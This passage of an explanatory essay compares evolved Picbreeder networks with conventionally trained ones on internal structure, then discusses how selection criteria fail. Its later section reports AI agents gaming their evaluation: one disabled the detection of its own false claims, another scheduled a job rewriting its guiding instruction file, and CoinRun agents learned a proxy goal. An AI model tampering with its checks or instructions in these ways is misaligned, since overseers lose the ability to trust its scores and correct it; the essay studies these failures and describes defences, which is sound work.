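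The networks are easy to inspect because each one takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A network's outputs for all the pixels therefore form a picture, and so does the activity of each neuron. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

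The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing certain weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink while keeping it recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the image in meaningless ways. A butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed but also released the complete set.

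*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* describes two kinds of internal representation. In a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. In a fractured entangled representation, it encodes one regularity in several places and mixes it with others. The paper suggests that large AI models may have the second kind, and that this may limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning.

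Both networks meet the target, so comparing only their images can't separate them, although one is a much better starting point for drawing a new face. A fixed criterion can separate them if it also covers how well each network keeps the image recognisable when its weights change. Someone who wants an adaptable network can use that criterion, and the Picbreeder network ranks higher on it. The experiment shows that the pixel target leaves out something people may want, which is a reason to add to the criterion rather than abandon it.

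Later work suggests that a search can partly reach the better structure by aiming for it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks by gradient descent and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. They scored each network by the share of its non-zero weights that they could alter slightly while an AI model still recognised the subject. Their best results were 0.18 for the skull, 0.28 for the butterfly and 0.24 for the apple, compared with 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 for the Picbreeder originals. Other ways of shrinking the networks to the same size scored 0. The results also depended on having the right number of layers, which differed from image to image.

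That score is an imperfect check. A weight that has no effect on the image would pass, so a network could score well by containing many useless weights. Do and colleagues accept that the score is imperfect and report that it agrees with what they see inside the networks.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added the missing preference to the training signal, so that training favours regular inner patterns as well as correct outputs. A second network tries to compress and reconstruct the activity inside the first, and the first receives a penalty when this is hard. With this penalty, a network trained to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular patterns inside and produced nearly the same image.

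They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a task on which networks tend to memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the median network could solve new problems after about one-twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, a standard method that keeps weights small. This comparison leaves out the work of training the second network. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that good structure might require open-ended search. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both papers, and in the newer one they write that a suitable penalty may be enough.

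In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the structure matters in use. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest of the image. Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks showed less damage than the trained ones on all four tasks that suited the Picbreeder networks' structure. When the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, every kind of network showed severe damage.

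Rewarding left–right symmetry during initial training reduced the damage to the butterfly by 47%, while rewarding symmetry about the wrong axis increased it. Lehman and Stanley suggest that optimising narrowly for performance may be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. In their own experiment, they judge every network by one fixed standard, the damage outside the retrained area.

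None of this settles what produced the good structure in Picbreeder. Its users had no fixed target, but they also liked symmetry, and its networks started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that several factors may have contributed and don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training. Their evidence about large models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but correct answers can't show whether a model is still disorganised inside.

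A practical way to look for hidden differences is to ask each candidate for something slightly different from what it was selected for, though this requires some idea of which differences will matter. Lehman and Stanley use the example of a V-shaped graph seen only between −1 and 1, which could be a V that goes on forever or one tooth of a repeating wave. A network organised around the V can easily change the slope, and one organised around the wave might easily change the frequency, so neither is better for every purpose.

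A measure of good structure can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues warned that the most compressed representation of the skull might leave out the ability to wink. The penalty in the later study favors patterns that are easy to compress, so training could satisfy it and still miss features that someone later needs. A wider criterion therefore answers the objection only to the extent that people know what they want besides present performance.

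### Changing the check or learning the guide

Each of the previous failures can happen while the final check works as its designers intended, but a capable system might also change the check. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents rewrite their own code, Zhang and colleagues observed an agent that raised its score by disabling the means of detecting its false claims, without fixing the underlying problem.

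Sheth and colleagues repeat another report about OpenClaw, in which an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file meant to guide its behaviour. People reportedly noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect to changing a score if the final criterion is written in that file.

A score that jumps without a matching improvement in outcomes is one sign of interference. So is any unexplained change to the evaluator's code, records or instructions. The basic protection is to keep the code, records and instructions where the system can't write to them, as AlphaEvolve does with its scoring code. A separate machine can then rerun the winning candidate and compare the results.

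Locking the scoring code is not enough if the system can still change the code's input. A program that counts error messages will report fewer errors if the system deletes the messages. The protection therefore has to cover the input as well as the code. Protection is harder still when people are the evaluators, because a system that talks to them can influence their judgement without changing any files.

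An agent can also learn the guide as its own goal, even if nobody tampers with anything. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right had always led to the coin in training, so the agents had earned the same reward whether they learned to run right or to reach the coin.

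As in the CoinRun test, researchers can look for a learned guide by putting the guide and the criterion in different places and seeing which one the agent follows. While the two coincide, a high score doesn't show which one it is following.

Designers can also separate the two during training, for example by placing the coin somewhere different in each level. But they can do this only for cues they have thought of. Looking inside the agent might reveal others. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that current methods for inspecting agents this way often need manual analysis and suit particular kinds of network. If an open-ended search produces a new kind, people might need years to understand it.

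Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that such a divergence isn't always bad. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it gave humans desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that were only rough guides to those ends. In rich countries, hunger now contributes to obesity. But people can also question their desires and care about justice, art or other species. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans going beyond what evolution selected for.

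There is good reason not to treat every explicit incentive as sacred. A designer who rewards agents for surviving in a simulated world may hope that they come to care about more than survival. By the designer's final criterion, the agents would be a success if they did and a failure if they came to care only about survival. Both kinds of agent might behave alike in the simulation, so the designer would need to test them in situations where survival and the hoped-for values conflict.
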